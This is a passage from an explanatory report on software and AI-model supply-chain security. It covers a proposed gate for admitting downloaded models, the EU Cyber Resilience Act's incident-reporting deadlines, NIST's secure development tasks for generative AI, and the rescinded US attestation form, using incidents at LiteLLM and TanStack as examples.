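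In the paper's example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code, so the gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, such as a safer format or a signature. If the team then loads the model in a sandbox and sees suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the model.

The paper is a position paper with no experimental results, and the walkthrough is an illustration. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a copy of the PyTorch dependency confusion attack, a collection of malicious Hugging Face files, and models with planted backdoors. They also plan to measure delays, false alarms on clean files, and the work that quarantine creates.

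The planned measure of coverage is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so the figure will mean little unless false alarms are reported too.

Neither set of claims records who approved the release, and the planned tests would not expose this gap. TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance, so a gate of this kind would probably have admitted them unless its scanner flagged the code. The gate also can't verify that a signed claim is true. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks can't fully detect backdoors, and they don't claim that the gate would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

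### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software, that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. The duty to report has applied since September 11, 2026, and covers products already on the market.

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident affecting the product's security. An incident is severe if, for example, it has put or could put malicious code in the product or on a user's systems. A malicious release under the example company's name would qualify.

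| Report | Deadline for a severe incident | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | Whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, and the countries affected |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment, and measures that users can take |
| Final report | One month after the notification | The likely root cause, the impact and the repairs |

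For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform the affected users.

The October attack on LiteLLM shows how tight the first deadline is. The company sells an enterprise version alongside its free package, so it probably counts as a manufacturer if it supplies the EU market. If it became aware of the attack when the outside researcher reported it at 12:06 UTC on October 21, its early warning was due by 12:06 UTC on October 22. Its notification was due by the same time on October 24, when the company was still working out how the attacker had got in.

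A stolen publishing token could be reportable even before anyone uses it, because the Act's definition of a reportable incident includes those that could lead to malicious code. But reporting "near misses" is voluntary, and the line between a near miss and a reportable incident is unclear. The Commission's guidance of July 27, 2026 isn't binding, but regulators are expected to follow it, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

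Manufacturers file through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) advises companies to register only when they have something to report. Registration takes a few minutes if the employee already has an EU login with multi-factor authentication, so the example company should create those logins now. It should also record when it first learned of an incident, because the platform currently sets the notification deadline 48 hours after the early warning and can show a notification as overdue too soon.

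#### Open-source projects

The duties the Act sets for open-source software depend on how the software is supplied. The manufacturer's duties don't apply to a project that nobody monetises, or to a person who contributes code to somebody else's project. Hosting packages on a registry doesn't in itself count as supplying them commercially. A company that makes money from its open-source product has the same duties as any other manufacturer.

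The "steward" falls between these. It is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must adopt a security policy and cooperate with regulators. ENISA says stewards' reporting duties begin only on December 11, 2027.

The European Commission says stewards face no administrative fines. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* warns that a July 2025 correction changed the wording of the exemptions, so stewards should read the corrected text. The article on penalties does not apply to anyone until December 2027.

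Companies that use open-source code therefore bear much of the burden. From December 2027, a manufacturer must carry out due diligence on third-party components, including free ones, and report any vulnerability it finds in them to the maintainers. The Commission may set up voluntary security attestations for open-source projects to make these checks easier.

#### What the Act leaves open

The Act will require a bill of materials that covers "at the very least the top-level dependencies". A list limited to those would have named PromptMink's clean-looking package but left out the malicious one it depended on. The essential requirements don't mention signed provenance or approval by a second person, although a manufacturer might find both necessary in its own risk assessment.

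Automatic security updates must be on by default where they suit the product, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out, so a cooldown is still possible. Manufacturers must also ship security fixes separately from new features where that is technically feasible. This would make it easier for the example company's customers to install fixes immediately and delay other updates for a week.

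### NIST's practices for AI developers

The US standards agency NIST has a voluntary guide called the Secure Software Development Framework. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, extend it to AI. Their document, SP 800-218A, assigns each task a suggested priority. These tasks bear most directly on the release path:

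| Task | What NIST suggests | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.1 | Separate development environments, and search them continuously for secrets in plain text | High |
| PS.1.3 | Protect model weights, for example with signatures and approval by several people | High |
| PW.4.4 | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired models before use | High |
| PS.2.1 | Provide hashes or signatures for models and their components | Medium |
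| PS.3.2 | Track the provenance of a model, its components and its derivatives | Medium |
| PO.3.3 | Configure tools to produce records of secure practices | Medium |
| PW.6.1 | Consider model formats that reduce the risk of malicious content | Low |

The low priority for file formats looks wrong for a company that downloads models, given the risk from pickle files, but NIST expects organisations to set their own priorities. It says SP 800-218A is "not a checklist", so a customer learns little just from a supplier's claim to follow it. The customer should ask which tasks the supplier adopted and see the records that PO.3.3 describes.

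The document excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems, so it offers little help with a live prompt edit like the one at xAI.

NIST is also revising the underlying framework. NIST's presentation on the draft of version 1.2, released in December 2025, describes new practices for continuous improvement and reliable updates. NIST planned to publish a final version by March 31, 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still showed the draft as the latest news in April.

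### US policy and the case against paperwork

US federal agencies previously had to collect a statement from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. The government issued a standard form for this in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office ended the requirement. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, tells agencies to keep a complete inventory of software and hardware and to set assurance policies that match their own risks. Agencies may still use the form and may write contracts that require a bill of materials on request. The government had already dropped a plan to put the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*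 (2026). A supplier may therefore face different demands from each agency.

The memo argues that the old policy "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" but cites no costs or incidents to support this. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, writing for the industry group SAFECode, disputes the claimed burden of compliance. Lipner says a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet NIST's framework and produce the evidence as part of its normal work. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices.

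Mackey objects in *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* that optional wording lets suppliers avoid accountability. Mackey works for Black Duck, which sells software security products and has an interest in stricter rules.

The incidents give the memo's argument some support. Before the October attack, LiteLLM could truthfully have reported trusted publishing, signed images and release approval on a form describing its practices. The form would have looked good, but it would not have shown that LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked.

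Records of a particular release were much more useful. The build record for LiteLLM's October image named the wrong repository, and GitHub's run history showed that TanStack's malicious packages came from failed runs. PyPI's logs showed that LiteLLM had misstated how long the March versions were available. Build systems and registries produced these records automatically, and people outside the publisher could check them.

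The objection therefore applies mainly to general statements of good practice, and much less to evidence tied to specific files. Abolishing the form doesn't produce that evidence, but agencies can still ask for it. For cloud services, the memo says that a contract requiring a bill of materials should cover the software actually running in production, which is more informative than a list of what the supplier meant to install. An agency could add the credential and approval tests to the same contract and ask for new results whenever the supplier changes its release process.
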